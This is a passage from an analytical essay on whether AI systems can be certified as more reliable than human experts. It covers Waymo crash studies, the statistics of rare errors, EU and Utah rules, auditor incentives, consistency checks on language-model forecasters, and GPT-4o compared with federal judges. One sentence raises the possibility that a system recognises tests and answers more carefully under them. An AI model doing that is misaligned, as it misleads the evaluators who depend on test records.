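The latest peer-reviewed comparison uses that broader group. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published research on its own crash record. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared 127 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places and at the same times. The journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* has accepted the study, according to Awan (2026), a reprint of a Waymo post.

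People crash more at night and in dense areas, where Waymo's cars do much of their driving. Human drivers with the same pattern of miles would have crashed 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the local average. Compared with them, Waymo's cars were involved in:

- 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone (95% interval 77% to 88%)
- 86% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated (80% to 93%)
- 90% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injury (78% to 100%).

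Comparing Waymo with human drivers at the same hours is the right way to measure how it changes safety on today's streets. But this probably brings more drunk and tired drivers into the comparison, so the human benchmark is further from the careful and competent driver in British law. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human bar "way too low" in its headline about a similar study.

Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. If such drivers had half the injury crash rate of the matched benchmark, which is only a guess, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than theirs. Waymo also compares its system with a model of an attentive driver in simulated conflicts. This comparison is closer to the British standard, but it depends on the model being right.

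Researchers outside the company also found that Waymo's cars crashed less than human drivers, though the gap was smaller and the measure was different. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. *Rise of the machines*, a preprint by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), found that Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police.

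The main difficulty was deciding what counted as a crash. Companies had to report even trivial contact to the federal government, whereas human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. So the three researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Two of the three had to agree, and all three discussed the rest.

The researchers counted 64 such crashes for driverless Waymo cars. At the human rate there would have been about 200, so the lead would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed about 136 crashes. Allowing for chance variation in the number of crashes, the driverless cars had roughly 59% to 75% fewer. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample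 was small.

Injury figures also make driverless taxis look safer because some run empty, with nobody inside to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined crashes of several companies' driverless vehicles that met a fixed severity threshold. Someone was hurt in 28% of them, compared with 66% of similar human crashes. Among driverless vehicles with someone aboard, the figure was 44%, so empty vehicles accounted for about 42% of the gap. Occupancy affects how harmful a crash is once it happens, but it can't explain most of Waymo's lead, because airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard, and airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes.

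An average crash rate can also hide a high rate of one dangerous kind of crash. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) divided crashes over 56.7 million miles into eleven types and found none in which Waymo did significantly worse than people. Waymo's rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower than the human benchmark.

### Errors too rare to count

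Deaths are the most important outcome, but their rarity makes them the hardest to measure. The United States has roughly one for every 90 million miles of driving. The same problem arises wherever certification requires ruling out a rare but serious error.

Suppose a regulator wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a system errs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. If its true error rate is p, the chance of n cases in a row without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ, assuming that the cases are independent. The regulator needs a run long enough that a system with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would get through it only 5% of the time:

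n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

This comes to about 30,000 cases, which is three divided by the error rate to be ruled out. A single error during the test raises the number of cases required.

| Errors the test allows | Cases needed | Chance that a system twice as good passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 47,000 | 31% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% |
| 5 | 105,000 | 57% |

The last column is for a system that errs in 1 case in 20,000. It is twice as good as required but would probably fail the shortest test, because it would average 1.5 errors in 30,000 cases. By the same arithmetic, a perfect score on the 198 patients with more than mild disease in the IDx-DR trial would have shown only that the program misses fewer than about 1.5% of such patients.

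The answer key also has to be nearly perfect. If 1% of the recorded answers are wrong, a flawless system will appear to make about 300 errors in 30,000 cases, and experts will have to re-examine each one. Showing that a system beats people at this level also requires an equally precise measurement of the human error rate, which few professions have.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organization RAND applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US traffic death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If the cars were 20% safer than people, showing this would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet.

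By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, just short of the smaller distance, 275 million miles. The company says this is still too few to test for a difference in deaths. The smaller distance would be enough only if nobody had died, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Outcomes more common than deaths provide evidence sooner. Waymo's figures imply about 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries where the human benchmark predicts 58, a difference far too large to be luck. This makes fewer deaths likely but not certain, since a system could avoid nearly all ordinary crashes and still have a rare fault that kills.

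Failing a bad system takes much less driving. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a University of Michigan test track. The system showed 6 of 14 basic driving skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average driver. A short independent test can therefore keep a dangerous system off the road, even though it can't certify that a good one is safer than people.

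### What the EU and Utah check

The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. The developer has to show that it manages risks, controls the quality of its data, keeps records and allows for human oversight. The system's accuracy has to be "appropriate" for its purpose, and the developer must state it in the instructions. The assessment does not require a comparison with the recruiters or loan officers who would otherwise decide, so a hiring program could pass even if it picks worse candidates than recruiters do.

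For most uses the Act lists, developers do the assessment themselves. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, examine some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside approval, including many medical devices. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Medical devices already have separate European rules, under which IDx-DR carries a CE mark, according to *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*.

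In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic, a telehealth company, renews prescriptions for common long-term medicines without a doctor approving each one. The pilot excludes painkillers liable to abuse and several other kinds of drug. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system handles that class alone. The arrangement is a temporary exemption from the usual rules, so it doesn't certify that the system is as good as a doctor.

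If the doctors find no errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate is probably below about 1.2%, or 120 errors in 10,000 renewals. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how often doctors make the same mistakes, and on whether a wrong renewal means a wasted prescription or a dangerous drug interaction.

Doctronic also told the state that its system's treatment plans had matched doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. That figure measures agreement with doctors, so it has the limits of any test that treats human judgments as the correct answers. Renewing a blood-pressure prescription is also a different task from treating a new complaint.

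### Why certificates lapse

A certificate covers the version the certifier examined, used on cases like those in the test. Developers update AI systems far more often than most medical devices change. IDx-DR needed a new FDA clearance in June 2022 for version 2.3. According to Innolitics, the evidence was a re-analysis of the original trial's data that compared the new version with the reference standard and the earlier version, again without human readers. Innolitics reports a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.1% for the new version. Reusing the old cases is a good way to check that an update hasn't broken anything, but it provides no evidence about patients seen since the trial.

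Updates are a particular problem when errors are rare. Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many versions of its software, because a single version has too few miles for reliable statistics. Each new release starts with no miles in that record. Waymo therefore uses its crash record to check its methods after the fact, and decides whether a new release is safe enough through tests and a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is reasonable.

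Since 2022, American law has let the FDA approve some updates in advance by accepting a predetermined change control plan, in which a developer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. The maker of an eye-screening program, for example, might plan to add a second camera and promise to release the new version only if it detects disease in at least 85% of a fresh set of 500 diseased eyes. If the new version passes, the company doesn't have to apply again. A change outside the plan, such as also screening for glaucoma, would still need a new review. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for changes that the developer specified at the first assessment.

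An unchanged program may still be used on different cases from those it was tested on. An earlier, almost identical version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory collection of images, ten points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to less practised photographers and partly to a more demanding reference standard. German researchers have since used the program on inpatients at a specialist diabetes centre, who are likely to be sicker than the primary care patients in the American trial. A certificate based on that trial can't establish how well the program performs on these inpatients.

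Monitoring after approval can find such problems if somebody collects the right data. A clinic that follows up only the patients the program flags will learn about the program's false alarms but not its misses. In the IDx-DR trial, about 4% of the patients the program cleared had the disease. A health service would have to send a random sample of about 200 cleared patients for a full examination to notice if that share doubled.

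Self-driving car companies in the United States have to report crashes but not mileage, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for companies that keep their mileage private. Teoh and colleagues say that reading every crash description by hand will become unsustainable as fleets grow. IIHS concludes that the present system can't support continuous monitoring if fleets expand greatly.

### Who pays the certifier?

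Certification costs money, and the developer usually pays. The IDx-DR trial lists the company that makes the program among its affiliations. The company's influence was limited because the program was frozen, the targets were set beforehand, and an outside reading centre produced the answer key. The FDA then made the decision. Device makers pay fees towards the cost of the FDA's reviews, but they can't take an application to a competing US regulator.

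Developers in Europe can choose among notified bodies, which gives those bodies an incentive to be lenient. Suppose three certifiers would each wrongly pass a bad system 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A developer with a bad system who can try all three has a 27% chance of getting a certificate. A public record of every application, including the failures, would expose these repeated attempts.

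A process certificate can be weak evidence about the product itself. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved its quality system. TÜV Rheinland checked procedures and paperwork, and PIP hid the silicone from the inspectors. French authorities withdrew the implants in 2010.

AB 1405, a bill introduced in California in 2025, would create a public state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The register would make it easier to find out who carried out an audit and to hold them responsible. It would not test any AI system, and enrolment isn't evidence that an auditor is competent to compare one with human experts.

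Changing who chooses and pays the auditor can make audits much more accurate. Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested this with pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, in a study published in 2013. Normally, each factory hired its own auditor. In the experimental group, auditors were assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment made these changes together, it can't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment alone. AI certification could copy all of them. Developers would pay into a common fund, a public body would assign the testers, and a second team would repeat a sample of the tests.

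## What can be claimed where answers are disputed or cannot be checked?

Many questions that people put to AI systems have answers that can't be checked the way an inspector can recheck a factory's pollution readings. Sometimes a right answer exists but nobody can find it, as when someone asks how a police budget cut that never happened would have affected crime. In other cases, competent people disagree about what makes an answer right. Two court judges can know all the facts and precedents and still disagree about whether to follow a precedent that leads to a cruel result. More evidence could help with the question about crime, but it wouldn't settle the judges' dispute.

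Some philosophers think moral questions have right answers that are merely difficult to find, and others think the answers depend on the outlook of whoever is judging. Anyone who claims that an AI is more reliable than people about ethics has to say which view the claim assumes.

### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

People claim to know many things they can't check. For example, physicists are confident that a star continues to exist after it has moved too far away for its light ever to reach us. *Can AI do philosophy?* uses this example to argue that AI systems could also get uncheckable questions right. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger, wrote the essay while visiting Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI.

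The essay describes a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman, in which developers would train several extremely capable AI systems, each with its own "epistemic constitution", or general approach to reasoning. One might put great weight on intuitions about particular cases, while another might prefer simple theories even when they fit the data slightly less well. Developers would then test the systems on subjects with checkable answers, such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting. They would put philosophical questions to whichever system did best, and trust its answers. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Shulman also says AI could give expert advice on history, foreign affairs and the intentions of other countries' leaders.

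One objection is that the best way to reason about checkable questions may not be the best way to reason about questions that can't be checked. Bentham's Bulldog accepts this possibility. Success in science may depend mostly on finding simple theories that fit the data, while success in ethics may depend on starting from the right intuitions. A system that reasons flawlessly from a mistaken moral premise can still reach a mistaken conclusion.

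This objection weakens the case for ranking AI above people only if the AI's accuracy drops more than people's does on uncheckable questions. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of checkable questions and human experts are right on 80%. If both lose 15 points on uncheckable ones, the AI still leads by 75% to 65%. If the AI loses 30 points and the experts lose 10, the experts lead by 70% to 60%. Nobody can measure either loss directly.

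The online post *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* gives a reason to fear that the AI would lose more. It compares philosophy to hands, which early image generators often drew with four or six fingers even when the rest of the picture was good. AI systems could likewise be much worse at philosophy than at science. The comparison is more worrying now that image generators usually draw hands correctly. Developers knew what to fix because anyone can see that a hand has six fingers, but a subtle error in a moral argument is not obvious in this way.

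Bentham's Bulldog replies that if systems with excellent methods in every other subject can't do good philosophy, it is hard to see how anyone could be assured of right answers. The training that makes a system accurate elsewhere might also improve its intuitions. For example, people tend to neglect the size of a problem because they can't picture large numbers, and an AI might not make that mistake. Developers could also combine the views of several successful systems, so that any one system's quirks would matter less.

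In the comments on Forethought's site, a reader objects that the lack of an assured method is no reason to rely on a past record alone. We can also ask whether the principles a system reasons from are plausible in themselves, and adjust for known differences between subjects. Another suggestion in the discussion is to include uncheckable questions where we are already confident of the answer, such as whether pointless torture is wrong. This would expose a system with badly mistaken values, but it relies again on an answer key that people wrote, and it does not test the system on the disputed questions where advice would be most useful.

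Another reader disputes the example of the distant star. Physicists believe that the star still exists because their theories imply it, and those theories have passed many tests on observable things. This is a good reason to trust a successful method on some questions that cannot be checked, but no well-tested theory implies that it is wrong to break a promise in order to help a stranger. A forecast for 2080 falls between these two cases, because methods that work over a few months may still help, but the conditions that made them work may not last.

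Agreement between AI systems is only weak evidence that they are right if they learned from the same books and websites and so share mistakes. A system that can recognize a test may answer more carefully during tests than at other times, which makes its record on checkable questions weaker evidence of its reliability on questions that can't be checked.

Bentham's Bulldog also proposes that human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, rather than on whether they agree with the conclusions. The best systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. This works only if evaluators can recognize better philosophy than they can produce, as many people can recognize a great novel without being able to write one. A reader doubts that this holds for philosophy. Researchers could partly test this ability by having weaker systems grade stronger ones on hard mathematics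 with known answers, but applying the result to ethics would again assume that success on checkable questions carries over to uncheckable ones.

Bentham's Bulldog estimates about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. That is reasonable optimism for someone planning research, but it is far too uncertain to support a certificate.

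### What consistency checks can expose

Even when nobody can tell whether an answer is right, two answers may contradict each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes a general test for such contradictions. The tester finds questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, asks the system each one separately, and looks for answers that break the relation. For example, if a forecaster gives a football team a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage.

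Suppose an AI says there is a 60% chance that a town will flood this year. Asked separately, it says there is a 60% chance that the town will not flood. The true chances must add up to 100%, but these add up to 120%. If the true chance of a flood is p, the two errors are

|0.6 − p| and |0.6 − (1 − p)|

and they always total at least 0.2. At least one forecast is therefore wrong by 10 percentage points or more. The check can't show which. If the true chance of a flood is 60%, the forecast of a flood is exactly right and the other is 20 points too high. If the true chance is 50%, both are 10 points too high.

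The contradiction would also cost the AI money. Someone could sell it two tickets at 60 cents each, one paying a dollar if the town floods and the other paying a dollar if it doesn't. The seller would collect $1.20 and pay out $1 either way. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses the size of such guaranteed profits to measure how badly a set of forecasts conflicts, so that different kinds of contradiction can be compared on one scale.

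Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy here either, and an inconsistent forecaster can be more accurate than a consistent one. Suppose the town floods. A forecaster who said 80% for a flood and 30% for no flood contradicted herself, but her Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.09, where lower is better. One who said 50% for both was consistent and scores 0.25 on each.

Fluri and colleagues used several such checks on two OpenAI models, both long out of date. The table shows how often each model's answers broke a rule by a wide margin. For the probabilities of an event and its opposite, which should add up to 100%, that means a sum below 80% or above 120%.

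| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| The same question in other words | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Figures that can only move one way | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The third check includes questions such as how many people will have climbed Mount Everest by a given year, a number that can't fall over time. GPT-4 did much better than its predecessor except on the most complicated check, which covers conditional probabilities.

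The same method works for legal decisions. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 criminal suspects and asked whether each should get bail. They then changed the records to make them clearly better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it when the record was worse. These inconsistencies show that the model made mistakes, even if nobody knows the right bail decisions.

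A system can fail a consistency check and still outperform people. Leela Chess Zero plays far better than any human, but Fluri and colleagues found many contradictions in its evaluations of positions. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating the board doesn't change who should win. But Leela's evaluation changed by more than a quarter of a point, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 0.6% of the 200,000 positions tested. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but after that move it put Black's chance at zero. To compare an AI with people, researchers would have to give people the same sets of questions and count their contradictions too.

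Consistency may still be a useful clue to accuracy. Paleka and colleagues measured how often AI forecasters contradicted themselves and compared this with their Brier scores on questions that had since resolved. For a check on conditional probabilities, the correlation was 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. The models' error rates on a general-knowledge test were a poorer guide, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. Some other consistency checks had almost no connection with accuracy. The tests covered only a few forecasters, and Paleka and colleagues note that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate.

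Consistency becomes a weaker sign of accuracy once developers start to aim for it. A program that answers 50% to every question passes several of the consistency checks without using any information about the questions. Paleka and colleagues also built a program that adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks the program used, but did not reliably become more accurate or more consistent on other checks.

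For long-range forecasts, consistency checks can give an early warning and little more. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks built from questions that resolve by the end of 2028. Failing many of them shows, years before the outcomes are known, that some of a system's forecasts are wrong. Even if the system passes them all, its accuracy can't be judged until the questions resolve.

### Language models and federal judges

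Consistency checks assume that a true answer exists. In law, people who agree about the facts may disagree about what counts as a correct decision, so it is hard to say whether an AI or a court judge did better on the same case.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary of the study, the case came from the international tribunal that tried war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. In its four versions, the defendant came across as either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision was either consistent or inconsistent with precedent. Comparing the versions shows how much each factor influenced the outcome.

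Precedent strongly influenced GPT-4o, but sympathy didn't. The federal judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students in the same experiment behaved much like GPT-4o. Tech.co's *Study* reports that GPT followed precedent in over 90% of cases and the students in 85%, and that sympathy swayed the judges 65% of the time. The judges' figure measures the influence of sympathy rather than precedent, so we can't compare it directly with the other two. Posner and Saran tried rewriting the model's instructions to make it decide more like the judges, with little success.

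The evidence about the judges is weak. Only 31 judges took part, split across four versions of the case, so about eight decided each version. If precedent had changed the rate at which judges upheld the decision by 20 percentage points, a group this small would usually not have shown it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that sympathy influenced the judges than that precedent didn't. Running GPT-4o many times gives much more precise results, but only about one model and one case.

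A later experiment by Posner and Saran tested the more technical question of which law applies to a dispute. In some versions a fixed rule settled the question, while in others a looser standard left more room for judgment. GPT made no errors under either. The judges made errors under both. They followed the law somewhat more often under the rule, but chance could explain the difference. Because this question has a fairly clear legal answer, the result supports a claim of greater reliability better than the war crimes case does, but it covers a much narrower part of what judges do.

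GPT-4o's strictness in the war crimes case makes it a better judge only under a formalist theory of judging, in which court judges should apply the existing rules and consider nothing else. Under other theories, a court judge should sometimes soften or depart from a rule when following it would be unjust. Suppose an AI and a court judge each decide equal numbers of each of the four versions of the case. The AI always follows precedent. The court judge does too, except when precedent goes against a sympathetic defendant. A formalist would mark the AI right in 100% of cases and the judge right in 75%. Someone who thinks the sympathetic defendants deserved mercy would reverse those scores for the same verdicts.

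Posner and Saran don't claim that the model did better than the judges. They point out that it resembled the students, whom most people would consider unqualified to be judges. They add that deciding which side did better may depend less on progress in AI than on old disputes about the nature of law. According to a Washington Post column about the study, excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, the result reveals either the judges' fallibility or their superior wisdom. In *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (2025), Norton and Rapoport, a judge and a law professor, quote the suggestion that departing from rules may be one of human judges' strengths.

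The second reading is less persuasive for this case than for judging in general. Even the many people who want court judges to have some discretion may doubt that an appeal about war crimes should depend on how likeable the defendant seems. They would need to argue that the judges noticed something morally relevant and didn't simply feel sorry for him, and the experiment can't show which happened. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture in which Posner said that language models are unlikely to replace human judges soon.

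The experiment supports the narrower claim that, in one simulated appeal, GPT-4o followed precedent more strictly than a small group of federal judges did. Formalists and their opponents can both accept this but disagree about whether it counts in GPT-4o's favor.

### Right decisions for the wrong reasons

Some legal scholars would reject an AI judge even if every decision it made were right. Afrouzi's *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024) describes two imaginary creatures that can predict a human judge's rulings word for word. A Martian does it by tracking every particle in the universe, and a "syntax monster" does it from patterns of characters in earlier texts. Suppose each becomes a judge and rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the Martian can only describe how particles moved and the monster can only say which words tend to follow which,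 so neither can give Tom a reason why he should pay.

Afrouzi argues that in any desirable legal system, a decision must have both the right outcome and the right kind of rationale, one that at least addresses why it is justified. An AI system that works from correlations can't supply such a rationale, however accurate it becomes. This objection goes further than the demand by some philosophers that experts have understanding. A patient wants a correct diagnosis, which a program can give without understanding why it is correct, but Afrouzi holds that the reasons for a court's decision are part of what makes it valid.

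If that is right, a record of correct outcomes measures only part of what a court judge does. But present AI systems may not be like the syntax monster. A language model can give Tom legal reasons, respond to his objections and sometimes change its ruling. Afrouzi would say that the text still comes from correlations. Others would reply that a process can consist of correlations at one level and still follow reasons at another, just as a human judge can follow legal reasons although no single brain cell understands the law. The thought experiment stipulates that the monster judges only by correlation, so it can't settle whether a real system does too.

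In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) replies to a closely related argument, that machines shouldn't replace court judges because machines can't explain how they really reached their decisions. Cox points out that good human judges often can't do this either. They sometimes face normative uncertainty, meaning they don't know what they ought to do even when they know all the facts. A judge who handles this uncertainty rationally may write an opinion that doesn't match her actual reasons.

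Suppose a landlord wants to evict a tenant. The judge thinks it 60% likely that she should follow the literal text of the housing law, which favours the landlord, and 40% likely that she should follow its purpose, which favours the tenant. Wrongly letting the tenant stay would do 1 unit of harm, and wrongly evicting him would do 5. The expected harm is 0.4 × 5 = 2 if she rules for the landlord and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 if she rules for the tenant. She therefore rules for the tenant, although she thinks the landlord's reading is more likely to be correct. In her written opinion, she will probably defend following the law's purpose as if she were convinced it was right.

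Cox's reply weakens the case for human judges that rests on explanation, but it doesn't fully answer Afrouzi. Although the judge in this example left her real reason out of the opinion, she had one and could defend it if asked. Afrouzi objects that an AI has no such reason.

Normative uncertainty is also a problem for AI judges. Their supporters say that people have a right only to the better decision, whoever makes it. According to Cox, this assumes that we know what "better" means, or that we can simply pick a definition and build it into the machine. In the eviction case, a machine built to follow the literal text would evict the tenant every time, without accounting for the 40% chance that this approach is wrong or the much greater harm if it is. The machine can fail even when no trade-off is needed. If the literal text permits two rulings equally and the law's purpose favours one of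 them, that ruling is better on one theory and no worse on the other, but a machine that follows only the text has no basis for choosing it.

Cox's argument applies most directly to machines with a fixed objective. Developers could instead tell an AI to weigh several theories of law, and a language model may already do something like this. But somebody would still have to decide how likely each theory is to be right, and how to compare a harm under one with a harm under another. Better performance in court can't settle either question, because people who disagree about the answers will also disagree about which performance was better.

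### What ratings of moral advice can show

Several researchers have tried to compare AI with people on moral questions by asking the public. In 2024, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without telling them which was which. The participants rated GPT-4's reasoning higher on almost every quality, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. The researchers then asked the participants to identify the computer's answers, and they did better than chance.

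In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues set a higher human standard by comparing advice from GPT-4o with advice from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Both studies used models that are now old, and a current model might get higher ratings.

Ratings like these show how advice seems to its readers, which matters if the aim is to write advice that people will consider and perhaps follow. They also count against the idea that AI advice on moral problems must sound crude or inhuman. But a rating of "correct" is a reader's opinion. The ratings are evidence that GPT-4o gives truer moral advice than Appiah only if ordinary readers can recognize good moral advice better than he can give it. If moral questions have no answers independent of people's outlooks,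 the ratings show only that this group preferred the model's advice, and another group might not.

Style can also affect the ratings. A newspaper columnist writes to interest readers as well as to advise the person who asked, and may give a blunt answer that many readers dislike. Researchers could reduce this problem by giving both sides the same length limit and asking raters to identify specific faults, such as a missed obligation or an invented fact. Raters with different moral views could agree about many of those faults. The remaining disagreements would show where the ranking depends on the raters' values.

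### Keeping the disagreement

Most datasets of human judgments hide such differences. If 55 of 100 annotators call an online comment insulting, the majority label is the same as if all 100 had agreed. Proponents of an approach called perspectivism suggest keeping every annotator's label. They argue that on questions about offence, fairness or harm, a minority vote may reflect a reasonable view rather than a mistake.

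If each annotator's labels are kept, a program can learn to predict them separately instead of predicting a single majority answer. Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained such programs in 2022. The programs predicted the majority view at least as well as ordinary ones, and their uncertainty matched people's actual disagreements more closely. The same year, Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced "jury learning", in which whoever uses the program chooses the mix of people whose views it should represent. When they asked people who work with such systems to choose juries, the choices changed 14% of the program's decisions. A majority vote also depends on a jury, but whoever recruited the annotators has already chosen it, so the choice is easy to overlook.

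Once disagreement has been recorded, "more reliable" can mean better at predicting how people will judge. Suppose 60% of a population finds a comment insulting. A program that predicts a 60% chance that a randomly chosen person will be insulted has an expected Brier score of 0.24, where lower is better. A program that predicts a 100% chance scores 0.40. A person who assumes that others share her reaction has an expected score of 0.40 if she is insulted and 0.60 if she isn't, which averages 0.48 across the population. The first program therefore predicts people's reactions more reliably than such a person does, even though neither has established whether the comment really is insulting.

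A claim of greater reliability can also be limited to a particular standard. An AI might be more accurate than federal judges at applying a formalist reading of precedent, or more accurate than a social media company's staff at predicting what older users will find offensive. Outsiders can test both claims, and people can accept the results without sharing the standard. But combining the results into a general claim that the AI has better judgment also requires agreement on how to weigh the standards.

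Keeping every label is a poor idea when the disagreement comes from error. If 40 of 100 annotators miss a tumour, a program shouldn't report that the patient is 60% ill. Annotators may also have misread the instructions or clicked at random. Researchers can identify some of these errors by asking people the same question twice, clarifying the wording or having them explain their answers. Disagreement that remains after these checks is more likely to reflect a real difference in values, though it could still come from a mistake that many people share.

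### The case for expert judgment

One response is that somebody has to set the standards, and that it should be experts. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* that expert judgment is irreplaceable for evaluating AI on subjects such as healthcare, defence and politics. Most of them work for Forum AI, which builds evaluations of this kind, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion.

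Goldfarb and colleagues start from a 2009 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that experts' intuitions are trustworthy when the subject has regular patterns and the experts have had long practice with feedback on their mistakes. Goldfarb and colleagues add that experts see features that others miss. A layperson reading an AI's medical advice may notice its tone or length, while a doctor will notice whether it treats an urgent symptom as urgent. They also argue that AI developers can't credibly grade their own products.

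The company interviews senior experts about real AI answers, turns their reasoning into written standards, and has other experts apply those standards to a set of examples. It then adjusts an automated judge until the judge's verdicts match the experts'. In a test on news reporting, experts who rated whether answers were neutral had an agreement score of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The automated judge scored 0.86 out of 1 for matching the experts' consensus, on a different measure.

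These results show that an automated judge can apply an expert standard for neutrality quite closely, but not that the standard is right. The argument from psychology is weakest on this kind of question, because a journalist never finds out whether an article was neutral in the way a weather forecaster finds out whether it rained. Goldfarb and colleagues say only that the subjects they list "arguably" include tasks that meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions. The company's own method also limits what "irreplaceable" can mean, since the automated judge gives verdicts without the experts once they have set the standards and labelled the examples.

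Goldfarb and colleagues recognize that experts can disagree for good reasons, which they call "reasonable pluralism". When this happens, they ask a larger group of experts, and if that group can't agree either, the majority decides. This is a practical solution, because an automated judge needs some label to learn from. But a system that fails on such a question may have given an answer that almost half of the experts would defend. If the company reported how the experts had split, readers could distinguish such an answer from a mistake that every expert recognized.

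## Is there any neutral way to rank one source above another?

Experts who can't agree on the right answer can at least take a vote. Some philosophical objections apply even where everyone agrees what a right answer would look like, as with medical scans or weather forecasts. These objections question who is competent to check an AI that knows more than its checkers, whether any check can avoid assuming what it is meant to prove, and whether a ranking can hold for people who reason by different standards.

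### Can novices certify experts?

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. An AI that outperforms every doctor would put the doctors themselves in that man's position. The objection runs as follows:

1. To certify that an AI judges better than experts, somebody has to tell who is right when they disagree.
2. Telling who is right takes at least as much knowledge of the subject as the better judge has.
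3. If the AI really is better, no human has that much knowledge.
4. So no human can certify that the AI is better.

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) considers a novice who hears two experts disagree and has no opinions on the subject that she would rely on. The philosopher John Hardwig had described a layperson's trust in an expert as blind. Goldman replies that the novice may have reasons to think one expert's case is better, even if she can't follow it. She can look at how well each expert answers the other's arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what qualifications they hold, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before.

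Most of this evidence is weak. A well-coached speaker can win a debate without knowing more than their opponent. Information about bias is easier to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which conclusions were unfavourable in 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organizations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. That is a good reason to be wary of a company's report on its own AI, but it isn't evidence of whether the AI works.

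Agreement among experts adds less than it seems to if they depend on one another. Suppose a patient thinks a lump is as likely to be harmless as not. Doctor X, who calls 80% of harmless lumps harmless but also 20% of dangerous ones, says it is harmless. The patient should now be 80% confident. If a second doctor, Y, agrees with X, the effect depends on the ratio

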